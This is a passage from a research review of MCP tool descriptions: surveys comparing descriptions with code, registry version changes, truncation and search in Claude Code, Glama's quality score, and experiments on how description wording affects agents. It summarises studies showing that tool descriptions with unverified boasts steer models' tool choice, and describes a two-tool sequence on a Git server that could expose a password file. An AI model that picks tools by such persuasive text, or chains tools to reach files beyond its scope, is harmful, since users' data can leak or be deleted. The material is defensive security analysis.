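| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues count the last two groups, about 13% of servers, as substantially mismatched. DCIChecker's corrected figure of 13% is close to this only by coincidence, because it is a share of tools rather than servers, and the two programs compare the code with different texts.

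In MCPDiFF, "documentation" means the server's README and manifest. People read the README on a project's web page, but a host doesn't normally pass it to the model. In one of the paper's three case studies, the documentation for `longport-mcp`, which gives access to a stockbroker's services, omits functions called `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. These functions could surprise someone who installed the server based on its README. But if the server offers `submit_order` as a tool, the agent sees that name in the tool list, and the name makes the tool's purpose fairly clear.

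The development framework `mcpx-py` has the opposite problem. Its code contains an undocumented function, `killtree`, that can shut down any program on the machine. The paper doesn't establish that a model can call it. An analysis that starts from functions not called by any other function will find tools, but also test scripts and leftover code.

MCPDiFF ignores overclaims, the largest subtype in the other survey, because Li and colleagues consider only concealed functions a security risk. It also grades servers by percentage, which hides some serious cases. A server that documents nine of its ten functions would count as "mostly" matching even if the tenth could delete a database. The paper reports no manual check of the results.

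It did not find better matches between descriptions and code among servers that were more popular on GitHub. Partial or rare matches made up 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten stars and 24% of those with 1,000 to 9,999, though the second group has only 86 servers. Large projects probably do more than a README has room to list. The share also varied by marketplace, from 11% on MCP World to 22% on MCP Market.

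Shi and colleagues could not find a public version of MCPDiFF that they could run, so they wrote their own and tested it on their hand-labelled tools. It found 90 of the 197 real inconsistencies, while DCIChecker found 192. The comparison was uneven because DCIChecker's verdicts had determined which tools were in the sample. In the fairer test on altered tools, MCPDiFF found 38 of 40 data leaks and 26 of 40 state mutations, but only 11 of 40 overclaims and 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions. It does reasonably well at the task Li and colleagues designed it for.

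Security scanners can't replace either program. Agent Scan, a scanner from the security company Snyk, flagged 50 of the same 197 inconsistencies, and another scanner, MCP-Shield, flagged 21. They look mainly for other problems, such as malicious instructions. Their alerts may also be unreliable, since Afsar cites a large study in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts from MCP scanners.

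### Effects that the code does not reveal

DCIChecker follows function calls only three levels deep, but this leaves out little of a project's own code. At that depth, only 4.7% of the remaining calls led to functions in the same project. Another 43.3% led to external libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't open. It gives the model the library function's name without its code, so the model has to recall or infer what the function does.

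Huang, Tang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for MCP tools that expose private files. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes `git_add`, a tool on Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git. The tool passes a list of files to a library, which prepares them for the next saved version of a project. The researchers could see in the source code that the tool did this without checking where the files were, but they had to run the server to find out what followed. They added a file from outside the project, then called a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, which returned the file's contents. An attacker who could influence the list of files could have used this sequence to read a password file.

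An audit of each tool's description might well have passed both tools, since one adds files and the other shows changes, as their names suggest. The harm came from using them in sequence on a file that neither should have been able to reach, and comparing one description with one piece of code doesn't test for that.

Some values also exist only while a program is running. When an argument isn't fixed in the code, DCIChecker replaces it with a placeholder. If a tool reads a web address from its settings and sends data there, the model can detect that data leaves the machine but can't identify who receives it. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tests live servers over the internet, makes the similar point that source code analysis can't confirm access controls or deployment settings.

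The largest gap in these audits is in tools that hand their work to a remote service. Suppose the code behind `sync_contacts` makes one request, which sends the address book to a provider. The code shows the upload, but the provider's own software determines whether the address book is merged with the provider's list or one replaces the other, how long the data is kept, and who else receives a copy. A detector could compare every line of the tool's code with its description, find no contradiction, and still have no information about whether syncing deletes contacts.

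Afsar found that by August 2026, 49.7% of the MCP servers in the official registry were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% in July. Some operators of these servers publish source code, but users can't easily confirm that the operator is running the published version.

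## Descriptions that change or are cut before the agent reads them

The operator of a remote server can change its tool definitions as easily as its code, and every host that connects afterwards receives the new text. Developers of local servers can change theirs with each update. Some hosts also shorten long descriptions, or give the model only the tools' names until it searches for more. A survey records the definitions that servers offered when the data was collected, so a model choosing a tool months later may have different text in its context, or less of it.

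### A version history without tool definitions

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used the official registry's version history to measure how often servers change. The August 2026 snapshot covers 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. A record can include a short description of the server, the packages to install, the web address of a remote service and a publication date. None includes a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. If a developer deleted a warning from the description of `sync_contacts`, the registry would not record the change.

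Kraishan could therefore track only changes to a server's own listing. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their listing.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten server description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| New package | 991 | 11.1% |
| New remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package withdrawn | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address withdrawn | 586 | 6.6% |
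| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan reports that 40.6% of these servers changed "silently", meaning that their text or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Any edit to a server's description counts as a silent change, even a corrected spelling mistake, and about 90% of the servers with silent changes had an edited description. That description summarises the whole server and isn't part of any tool definition. It can change when the tools don't, and vice versa, so the 40.6% is a poor guide to how often tool definitions change.

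The 370 servers that moved to a different hostname are more worrying. An agent that uploads an address book to a familiar server might now be sending it to another company. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The risk depends on how the host finds the server. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, users of Claude Code, a coding agent, add a remote server by entering its address, so a later change in the registry presumably wouldn't redirect them.

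Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan infers that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. But that applies only to people who install a server on the day its author first publishes it. Authors probably notice and correct mistakes as soon as a listing goes live, so someone who installs the server months later would get the corrected version.

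Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious alert. The scanner matches text patterns and is often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 alerts by hand and confirmed 56% of them. The confirmed share ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection (flaws that let an outsider run commands).

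Of 120 files without an alert, two (1.7%) had a real problem. If the rate were the same across all 248,817 files the scanner read, about 4,100 would have missed problems, probably more than the number of real problems among its 4,719 alerts. This estimate is based on only two misses, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 1,200 to 14,700 files. The comparison between changing and stable servers doesn't adjust for size, and servers with more code have more alerts. These limitations don't affect the counts of changes, which come from comparing registry records.

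The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in any tool description. However, it had recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so this result covers only about a third of them.

Unlike the official registry, Glama, the registry that scores tool definitions, keeps a history of each server's definitions. At every scan, it compares remote servers' definitions with the previous set and flags suspicious changes. But its description of this process doesn't include a rate of change, and Kraishan's data can't be used to calculate one.

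### What a length limit removes

Claude Code truncates each tool description at 2KB, and Anthropic advises authors to put critical details near the start. Users have been able to change the limit since 22 September 2026. *Claude CodeのMCPツール説明文に2,048字上限、実際のサーバーで測ってみた* (AI実用ラボ, 2026), a Japanese blog post, quotes the changelog entry, which gives the default as 2,048 characters. The blogger measured six descriptions from one server, which ranged from 46 to 685 characters, so a typical tool's description is probably well below the limit.

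The limit matters for long descriptions, which are the most likely to include a warning. In the sample that Shi, Fu and colleagues checked for security guidance, the descriptions that had any averaged more than nine sentences. At roughly 150 characters per sentence, that is about 1,400 characters, which would fit within the limit, but some of the longest descriptions might not.

Suppose a developer expands the description of `sync_contacts` to 2,500 characters. The new text covers the tool's purpose, when to use it, both modes and several examples, and ends with "In mirror mode, the tool deletes online contacts that are missing from the phone." By default, Claude Code would drop the last 450 or so characters, including that sentence. The model would receive a thorough explanation of mirror mode that doesn't mention deletion. This could be worse than the original "Sync contacts", because the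 longer description looks complete and so gives a careful model less reason to ask the user. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention any signal to the model that text is missing.

A survey that requested the definition directly from the server would record the warning as present.

The author could avoid the problem by moving the warning to the first sentence. Putting it in the parameter description for `mode` would probably also work, since the changelog entry mentions only tool descriptions and server instructions (a server's general notes about its tools). The blogger at AI実用ラボ interprets the entry the same way. The blogger's longest tool definition was 2,665 characters including its input schema, but its description was only 685.

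Claude Code also changes tools in other ways before passing them to the model. The Claude API rejects schemas that offer alternative sets of parameters at the top level, so Claude Code merges the sets and adds a sentence at the start of the description explaining which parameters belong together. It leaves out tools whose schemas would still fail the API's checks and tells the model which ones are missing. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the added sentence counts towards the limit, but if it does, it could cause a warning later in the description to be cut.

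The model can also get an out-of-date definition. Claude Code can cache a server's tool list between sessions, though this is off by default unless Anthropic has enabled it for the account. With the cache on, Claude Code connects to the server only when the model first calls one of its tools. If a warning has been added to a tool's description since the last session, the model may choose the tool based on the old description.

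### Choosing from a list of names

Under Claude Code's default settings, the model starts with the names of MCP tools and each server's instructions, but not the tools' descriptions. When it needs a tool, it searches for one, and Claude Code loads the matching definitions. Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?* quotes the January 2026 announcement, which explains that servers with 50 or more tools were taking up a large part of the model's context.

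A writer for @IT, a Japanese technology site, noticed by accident that Claude Code listed 11 tools from a connected personal finance server but reported that they used 0 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The writer had assumed that connecting a server put its tool definitions into the context, and estimated that these would have taken up about 1,300 tokens.

The search covers tool names, descriptions, parameter names and parameter descriptions, and by default it returns the top five tools. On-demand loading delays a warning but doesn't remove it, because a model that finds `sync_contacts` receives its description, up to the length limit, before making the call. But a warning that recommends a safer tool is less useful with on-demand loading, because the safer tool may not be among the five and the model would have to search again.

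A vague name is a bigger problem. The name of Cloudflare's example tool `lookup` doesn't indicate what it looks up, so a model reading the list of names would have no reason to search for it. A good description can make up for this, since a search for "customer address" could match those words in the text. A tool called `run`, described as "Runs the job", has almost nothing to match, so a search is unlikely to find it. Blank parameter descriptions also make a tool less likely to be found, even when the parameters' meaning is obvious.

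@IT's writer had described one tool as returning "allocation by axis", and realised that someone asking about their investments would use other words.

A tool that the model never finds can't do any damage, although the agent may fail at its task or use a cruder tool. A clear name that makes a harmful tool sound harmless is more dangerous. If `sync_contacts` were called `backup_contacts`, a model looking for a safe first step would probably load it, and could then learn only from the description that it also deletes contacts.

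Tool names can also change before they reach the model. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* lists a 64-character limit on tool names in Claude, although the MCP specification allows 128. ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes a server that handles such limits by automatically shortening its tool names for outside users while keeping the full names internally. A survey of the source code would record the full names.

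Some developers now limit the length of their own tool descriptions. In codescout, a server for working with code, the developers keep every tool description to 300 characters and put longer advice in a guide that the agent has to request. `run_command` is one of five tools with longer documentation. Its description might look thin in a survey even if the guide is excellent, and an agent that never requests the guide sees only the short description.

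These effects vary by host and by setting. A user can make Claude Code load all of a server's definitions at the start, and a server's author can do the same for a single tool. Claude Code also loads everything at the start for some older models and some cloud services. So two people with the same server can have agents that start with very different information about it.

### What the scores on registries measure

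Glama grades the definition that a server returns, before any host shortens it. A warning 2,300 characters into a description can therefore raise a tool's score even though Claude Code may cut it before the model reads it.

A language model does the grading, and Glama calls the result the Tool Definition Quality Score. Glama's *Server Quality Checklist* gives the weights of the six dimensions and includes the grader's comments on real tools. The table shows the scores out of 5 for one of these tools, which adds a project to the project list in Claude's desktop app. The last two columns give registry-wide results for about 362,000 tools, from Shree's *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*.

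| Dimension | Weight | Example tool | Registry average | Tools below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clarity | 25% | 4 | 4.47 | 4.0% |
| Usage guidelines | 20% | 2 | 3.03 | 44.5% |
| Behavioural transparency | 20% | 2 | 2.90 | 46.1% |
| Parameter semantics | 15% | 4 | 3.19 | 14.0% |
| Conciseness and structure | 10% | 4 | 4.47 | 3.8% |
| Contextual completeness | 10% | 2 | 3.23 | 32.8% |

This score includes side effects under behavioural transparency, which covers whether a description discloses side effects, login requirements, rate limits and destructive behaviour. It has the lowest average of the six dimensions. The example tool got a 2 for it because its description omits effects such as overwriting existing settings, but its weighted total is still exactly 3.0, which Glama counts as a pass. A tool with a 1 for behaviour and a 5 for everything else would get 4.2, well above the 3.5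 needed for the top tier. The behaviour score is therefore a better guide than the total to whether a description discloses side effects.

Even a score of 5 for behaviour doesn't show that a disclosure is true. According to Shree, the score covers the tool's definition, not its behaviour. For this reason, Glama's *delimit_tdqs_lint* page, which describes a program that applies the same six dimensions to Python code, warns developers not to use the score for policy decisions.

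In a separate check, Glama runs open-source servers in an isolated environment and looks for suspicious activity, such as reading stored passwords or contacting addresses that appear in neither the server's manifest nor its source code. It publishes findings it calls "risky" on the server's page. This could catch some malicious servers, but an upload to an address in the source code wouldn't stand out, even if no tool description mentioned the upload.

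Other scores may give side effects less weight. ToolRank, described in *I built a Lighthouse for MCP tools*, divides its 100 points among findability, clarity, precision and efficiency, with no separate category for side effects.

Nobody appears to have validated Glama's score. *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (punkpeye, 2026), the announcement on Glama's blog, cites the two rubric surveys by Hasan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as the score's basis. Both surveys used their own standards and graders, so their results don't show that Glama's grader works. Shree lists reproducibility as one of the score's strengths because the same definition always gets the same result. But Glama reuses the old score when a definition hasn't changed, without running the language model again, so the identical results don't show that the model would give the same score twice.

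Glama's results also differ from those of Hasan and colleagues' survey, whose graders scored 56% of tools below 3 for purpose. Glama's grader scored only 4% that low. Glama covers far more tools, many of them newer, and some tool authors may have edited their descriptions to improve their scores. The graders also had different instructions. No published comparison separates these causes, so it's unclear whether descriptions have improved or Glama's grader scores more leniently.

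A direct test would give agents tasks with high-scoring and low-scoring tools and count the mistakes. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes similar tests for the company's own MCP server, which check whether a model picks the right tool after developers change a name or description. A similar test for side effects would also have to record what the calls changed.

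## Experiments that change the description and observe the agent

Surveys can count the gaps in tool descriptions, but experiments are needed to show whether those gaps affect what agents do. Four research groups rewrote the descriptions given to models, deleted parts of them or added advertising slogans, and recorded how the models' behavior changed. Agents completed somewhat more tasks with fuller descriptions. Wording had a much larger effect on which tool a model chose when several could do the same job than it had on task completion.

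These experiments measure task success and tool choice, not harm. An agent that used `sync_contacts` to get a user's contacts onto a new phone would count as successful even if the tool also sent the contacts to an advertising company.

### Rewriting the descriptions of 202 tools

Hasan and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every description they graded, then tested whether fixing them improves an agent's work. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks and 202 tools on 18 real servers. The tasks cover finance, code repositories, 3D design, navigation, browser automation and web search. Each task has one or more automatic checks (3.3 on average) that compare the agent's result with the correct one. An agent solves a task only if it passes every check.

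They produced the new descriptions in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini expanded each description to cover the points in the survey's grading rubric, except for examples.
2. The researchers wrote at least two requests for each tool, one that should work and one that should fail or return nothing, and ran them in Claude's desktop app. For a share-price tool, they asked for a month of Salesforce prices, which worked, and for a single day's price, which came back empty because the tool needs two different dates.
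3. GPT-4.1 mini combined its first draft with the records of these runs, so that the examples and limitations reflected what the tools had done.

A program between the agent and the servers then swapped the new text for the old, leaving the servers' code unchanged.

| Model | Results with the original text | Tasks solved | Average share of checks passed | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
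| GPT-4.1 | Published by the benchmark's creators | 18.2% → 29.4% | 0.41 → 0.47 | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Published by the benchmark's creators | 19.9% → 26.0% | 0.38 → 0.43 | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | Published by the benchmark's creators | 24.7% → 25.3% | 0.41 → 0.45 | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Run by the researchers | 15.6% → 21.2% | 0.33 → 0.39 | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain in tasks solved was 5.85 percentage points. Hasan and colleagues also report that partial completion, the average share of checks passed, rose by a median of 15.12% in relative terms, or four to six percentage points in absolute terms. The median number of steps rose by 67.46%. Results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

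#### The one paired comparison

The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions, because one run of the benchmark uses 200 to 300 million tokens and can cost up to $600. They compared the other three models with published results, so differences between the two teams' set-ups could account for some of the change in those three models' results.

Qwen3-Next solved 49 tasks with the new descriptions and 36 with the old ones, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.02). Hasan and colleagues report this p-value for the median gain of 5.85 points. But the test requires results for each task under both conditions, which they had only for Qwen3-Next, so the p-value applies to that model's gain of 5.6 points.

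Qwen3-Next also received a shorter rewrite than the other models because its context window was too small for the full text. Its version included only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. The best-controlled result therefore applies to a moderate expansion of the descriptions, and the evidence for the full rewrite is weaker.

GLM-4.5's small gain may not exist. It could not run the repository tasks with the new descriptions, but its published score includes them. Without those tasks, the published score would be 27.3%, which is higher than the 25.3% reported for the new text. (The paper's results for the separate subject areas imply 28.3% instead, so its own figures don't quite agree.)

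#### Extra steps and worse results

The increase in steps comes entirely from the three models without a paired comparison. Qwen3-Next averaged 26% fewer steps with the new descriptions. Elsewhere, the paper reports that this model took more steps on 74% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a lower average. In one navigation task, the model took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8. Longer descriptions may well lead some agents to explore more, but the 67.46% figure is a poor estimate of how many more steps they take.

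The 16.67% also reflects mostly small declines. It represents four of the 24 combinations, and converting the percentages into tasks shows that three of them got worse by a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 web searches instead of 15, but this comparison involved two different search services because the benchmark's original search server had usage limits and was replaced. Qwen3-Next used the new service with both sets of descriptions and improved from no solved searches to four.

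Three of the 13 combinations that improved did so by only one task. The clearest gains were in finance, where every model's success rate rose by at least 15 points. In browser automation, no model's result changed by more than one task.

The checks verify the format and content of the result, including answers that change over time. Hasan and colleagues don't describe any check for unwanted changes the agent makes while producing it. An agent could therefore gain points by exploring more tools, even if one of the extra calls altered something the user wanted to keep.

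### Which parts of the new text helped

To find out which additions mattered, the researchers repeated some of the tasks with parts of the new text removed (ablation). They tested five shorter versions on five combinations of a model and a subject area. The table shows the number of tasks solved in four of those combinations, leaving out web search because the search service changed.

| Text given to the model | Finance, GPT-4.1 (40 tasks) | Navigation, GPT-4.1 (45) | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder (33) | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder (19) | Total (137) |
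|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description (published results) | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Full rewrite | 23 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 47 |
| Full rewrite without examples | 22 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 45 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 27 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| Purpose and examples | 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 44 |
| Purpose and limitations | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Purpose and parameter explanation | 16 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that no single combination of description components is best everywhere. The totals suggest that a clear purpose and some advice on use do nearly as well as the full rewrite. The differences among the top versions are too small to rank them. The full rewrite may also have a slight unfair advantage, because the researchers chose three of the four test settings for the gains it had already produced there.

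Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but each combination had so few tasks that the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Parameter explanations contributed surprisingly little, probably because the model still had the input schema, which contained much of the same information.

#### Dates in the share-price tool

Hasan and colleagues give a Yahoo Finance example in which a vague description of the dates leads a model to download years of prices. The example is illustrative, not a measured result. Its improved server also has different parameters, so the better description isn't the only change.

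The ablations provide some measured evidence about this kind of problem. With purposes and guidelines alone, GPT-4.1 solved 27 of the 40 finance tasks, compared with 16 in the published results. Under the new guidelines for the share-price tool, the model should choose a period that includes trading days and set the end date a day late, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. A model couldn't have worked out the second point from the parameter name `end_date`, even if the date format were fully documented.

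With the full rewrite it solved only 23. Hasan and colleagues blame unclear additions, such as the confusing remark in the share-price tool's limitations. Their explanation is plausible, but the gap is only four tasks, and the rewrite changed every finance tool at once.

#### The cost of shortening a description

Agents often solved different tasks with the full rewrite than with the best shorter version. Across all five combinations, including web search, 46 tasks succeeded with both texts, 15 only with the shorter one and 11 only with the full one. The researchers suggest retrying failed tasks with the other text, which would have raised the success rate in navigation from 31% to 37.8%. But agents' behavior varies between runs, so retrying with the same text might also have solved some of the failed tasks, and the experiment didn't include that comparison.

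They also propose dividing the description into fields so that a host could load only the parts it needs. This would save space, but it could be risky if hosts chose the parts by success rate alone. Limitations helped less than guidelines in these tests, so a host might drop them first. If the warning about deleted contacts were in the limitations for `sync_contacts`, a model whose host dropped that field would never receive the warning, and a benchmark that checks only the result might not detect the omission.

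### Taking documentation away

Xiong and colleagues tested the opposite change. After using GPT-4o to complete the documentation of ToolBench's web APIs, as described earlier, they removed parts of it. Nine models attempted 212 requests with four versions of the documentation. The table gives the percentage of requests each model completed.

| Model | Full documentation | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | Neither |
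|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
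| Average | 60.0 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 55.1 |

On average, removing the function descriptions lowered performance by 1.9 percentage points, removing the parameter descriptions lowered it by 3.9, and removing both lowered it by 4.9. Parameter descriptions mattered more for every model except GPT-4o. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a function does from its parameters, but can't work out the parameters' values from the function's purpose.

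This result and the ablations, in which explaining the parameters hardly helped, both fit the view that a model benefits from having each parameter explained once and gains little from repetition. Hasan and colleagues added explanations to the tool description and left the schema in place, while Xiong and colleagues removed parameter descriptions.

Even with no descriptions, the models completed more than 90% as many requests as before. GPT-4o's loss of 2.5 percentage points is about five of the 212 requests. Differences of a point or two may be chance. For example, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better without function descriptions, and two models did better with no descriptions than with only the parameter descriptions missing.

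The function names probably explain why the losses were so small. A model can guess what `searchvideos` does, and a wrong guess about a lookup usually leads to nothing worse than another call. ToolBench's requests also came from the tools' own documentation, which may have helped. The result is reassuring about lookups, but it gives little reason to let an agent guess the `mode` of `sync_contacts`.

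#### Recovering from a wrong guess

A second experiment in the same paper tested the effect of a bad guess. The researchers took records of agents working correctly, added one faulty call at the end, and let each model continue from there. They compared completion rates with and without the faulty call.

| Model | Loss after a call with no values | Loss after a call with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
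| GPT-4o | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.2 points | 13.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 points | 13.6 points |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 10.8 points | 20.3 points |

A call with no values is likely to produce an error message, which gives the model a reason to try again. A wrong value can produce a normal answer to the wrong question, and Xiong and colleagues report that agents tended to trust such answers and carry on. The larger Qwen model recovered almost completely from missing values, but when a value was wrong it recovered hardly better than the smaller model.

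GPT-4o handled both faults well, so not every model has this weakness. But no model could undo a deletion by noticing it afterwards. If `sync_contacts` accepted a wrongly guessed mode and returned "Sync complete", the agent would see no error to react to, and the contacts might already be gone.

### Competing for the model's choice

When a user has connected several similar tools, the agent first has to choose one. Wang and colleagues studied that choice with one model, GPT-4o mini. They gave each tool a random identifier instead of a name, so the model had to rely on the rest of the definition. They also started a new session for every request.

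For ten types of server, a language model wrote descriptions that were either good or poor on one of the four dimensions from the group's survey. Each server type had 100 requests, ranging from a brief "Read file." to a full account of the user's problem that included the file's location. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini chose the good and poor versions, and how the gap varied with the amount of detail in the request.

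| Dimension | Good version chosen | Poor version chosen | Gap | Gap for brief requests | Gap for detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points | 14.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points | 3.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |

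The gaps are in percentage points, so the relative effects are larger than they look. The model chose a description with a clear function nearly three times as often as one without. All the rates are low, probably because the model had many versions to choose from. The eight rates add up to 89%, which would fit a setup where the model saw all eight together and sometimes chose none, but the paper doesn't specify which versions were shown together.

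The pattern across requests makes sense. A request as short as "Read file." gives the model very little to match, so a clear statement of purpose helps most. With a detailed request, the model can also compare the user's needs with the tool's parameters and results.

GPT-4o mini had no access to the code, so it couldn't tell which descriptions were accurate. The effect of accuracy must have come from something in the accurate versions' wording, perhaps more precise details about the parameters. A false description with equally precise details would presumably have worked just as well.

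Completeness in this scheme covers parameters, return values and side effects. The experiment changed all three together, so it can't show whether a warning about side effects makes the model more or less likely to choose a tool. This matters because if an honest warning about deleted contacts led agents to prefer a rival tool, the rival's author would have a good reason to leave that warning out.

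#### One improved server against four others

The researchers then tested real servers. They collected ten groups, each with five servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group, they rewrote only one server's description to meet their standard. Across 1,000 requests, GPT-4o mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

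Wang and colleagues compare this with the 20% that each server would get if the model chose evenly. They didn't measure how often the model chose each server before its description was rewritten, so the exact gain is unknown. A server that already had the best description might have started well above 20%. But the model chose the rewritten server a clear majority of the time in all ten groups, and high starting rates are unlikely to explain that.

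They also report that the rewritten descriptions did not differ significantly in length from the originals. This makes it less likely that the model simply preferred longer text.

An author can reasonably conclude that a better description will attract more calls. The benefit to users is less certain, because the experiment ended when the model chose a server and didn't test whether the rewritten server completed more requests than the others would have. The rewritten server would also lose its advantage, a 72% share of the calls, if the other four authors improved their text too.

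### Choosing the tool with the best slogan

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered a model two copies of the same tool to separate the persuasiveness of the description from the quality of the tool. The copies had the same parameters and almost the same name, but only one had an edited description. The requests came from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that Afsar compared with the registry's tools.

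The researchers first gave both copies identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. To cancel out this bias, they ran every later test with the copies in both orders. Wang and colleagues don't report doing this in their competition, so the servers' positions may have affected some of their results.

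The next table shows how many times the model correctly used the edited copy for each correct use of the original. A value of 1 means the edit had no effect.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to be called "whenever possible" | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.43 | 0.99 |
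| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| A usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Several of these changes together | 12.19 | 11.22 |

Adding a boast to a tool's description did far more to get the tool chosen than adding an example that might help the model use it. The added claims didn't have to be true, and they didn't make the agent more accurate. GPT-4.1 answered 81.0% of requests correctly when the two descriptions were identical, and 80.6% when one contained all the edits.

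The boast about effectiveness increased a tool's use in all ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested. The effect was strongest in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which correctly used the copy that had the boast in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

These results make the 72% in Wang and colleagues' competition harder to interpret. Their rewritten descriptions said explicitly when to call the tool, which the other servers' descriptions may not have done. An instruction such as "Use this tool when the user wants to read a file" is useful information, but it also resembles a command to choose the tool. The experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the apparent command.

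A model's choice of tool is therefore poor evidence that the tool's description is accurate. Suppose two tools for syncing contacts both delete entries that are missing from the phone. An agent may well choose the one described only as the most effective way to sync contacts over the one whose description includes a warning about the deletion.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to resist particular phrases would solve the problem, because a tool's description would still not be verified against what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, which a trusted third party would compile from other agents' data. This record could expose a tool that often fails, but it would reveal a hidden upload only if someone had already detected it.

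All four groups tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their effect sizes may be out of date. Fan and colleagues' experiment with agent skills used some newer models, and the benefit of a repair differed so much between them that a single figure for "AI agents" would be misleading.

### Bug reports from public servers

If poor descriptions often caused trouble in everyday use, some of it should appear in bug reports. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined reports from servers written with MCP's Python kit in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. They narrowed 13,555 GitHub repositories to 279 by removing unpopular and unsuitable ones. These had 3,282 resolved bug reports, and the researchers classified 407 of them as related to MCP.

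The researchers sorted the 407 reports into five broad categories and surveyed people who work with MCP, who confirmed that faults in all five occur in practice. Their resulting advice covers connections, configuration, logging and response format, so the reports include much more than documentation. Any complaints about descriptions or schemas should be among the 407, so they would make up at most 12.4% of all the bugs reported, and probably much less.

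Poor descriptions may still cause failures often. Taraghi and colleagues studied faults in the servers' own code, not mistakes by the models that use them. A user whose agent picks the wrong tool is likely to blame the model or rephrase the request. Even someone who suspects the tool may not think that its description can have a bug.

In Hasan and colleagues' Yahoo Finance scenario, nothing crashes, so the agent's developers notice a problem only because responses slow down and costs rise. They have to examine the individual tool calls to trace the problem to the tool's description.

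## Judging risk from a description alone

A tool's description may lack a warning because the tool is harmless or because its author left the warning out. The text looks the same either way, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. An agent can only estimate how likely each explanation is, and the surveys supply some of the numbers for that estimate.

### What a missing warning is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let H mean that a tool has a side effect its user would want to know about, and let N mean that its description mentions no such effect. Then:

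```
P(H given N) =               P(N given H) × P(H)
               ---------------------------------------------------
               P(N given H) × P(H)  +  P(N given not H) × P(not H)
```

The agent needs the left-hand side, which is the probability that a tool has such a side effect when its description mentions none. The surveys cover only part of the right-hand side.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
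|---|---|---|
| P(H) | Share of tools that have such a side effect | No direct estimate |
| P(N given H) | Share of those tools whose descriptions omit it | No estimate |
| P(N given not H) | Share of all other tools whose descriptions mention none | No estimate, but presumably close to 1 |
| P(N given H) × P(H) | Share of all tools that have such a side effect and omit it | 2.8% to 11.2% in one audit |

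The audit, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, compared tool descriptions with source code. The lower figure includes only tools whose main inconsistency was an undeclared side effect (about 473 of 17,030), and the upper figure includes every tool the detector flagged. Neither figure separates trivial effects from harmful ones.

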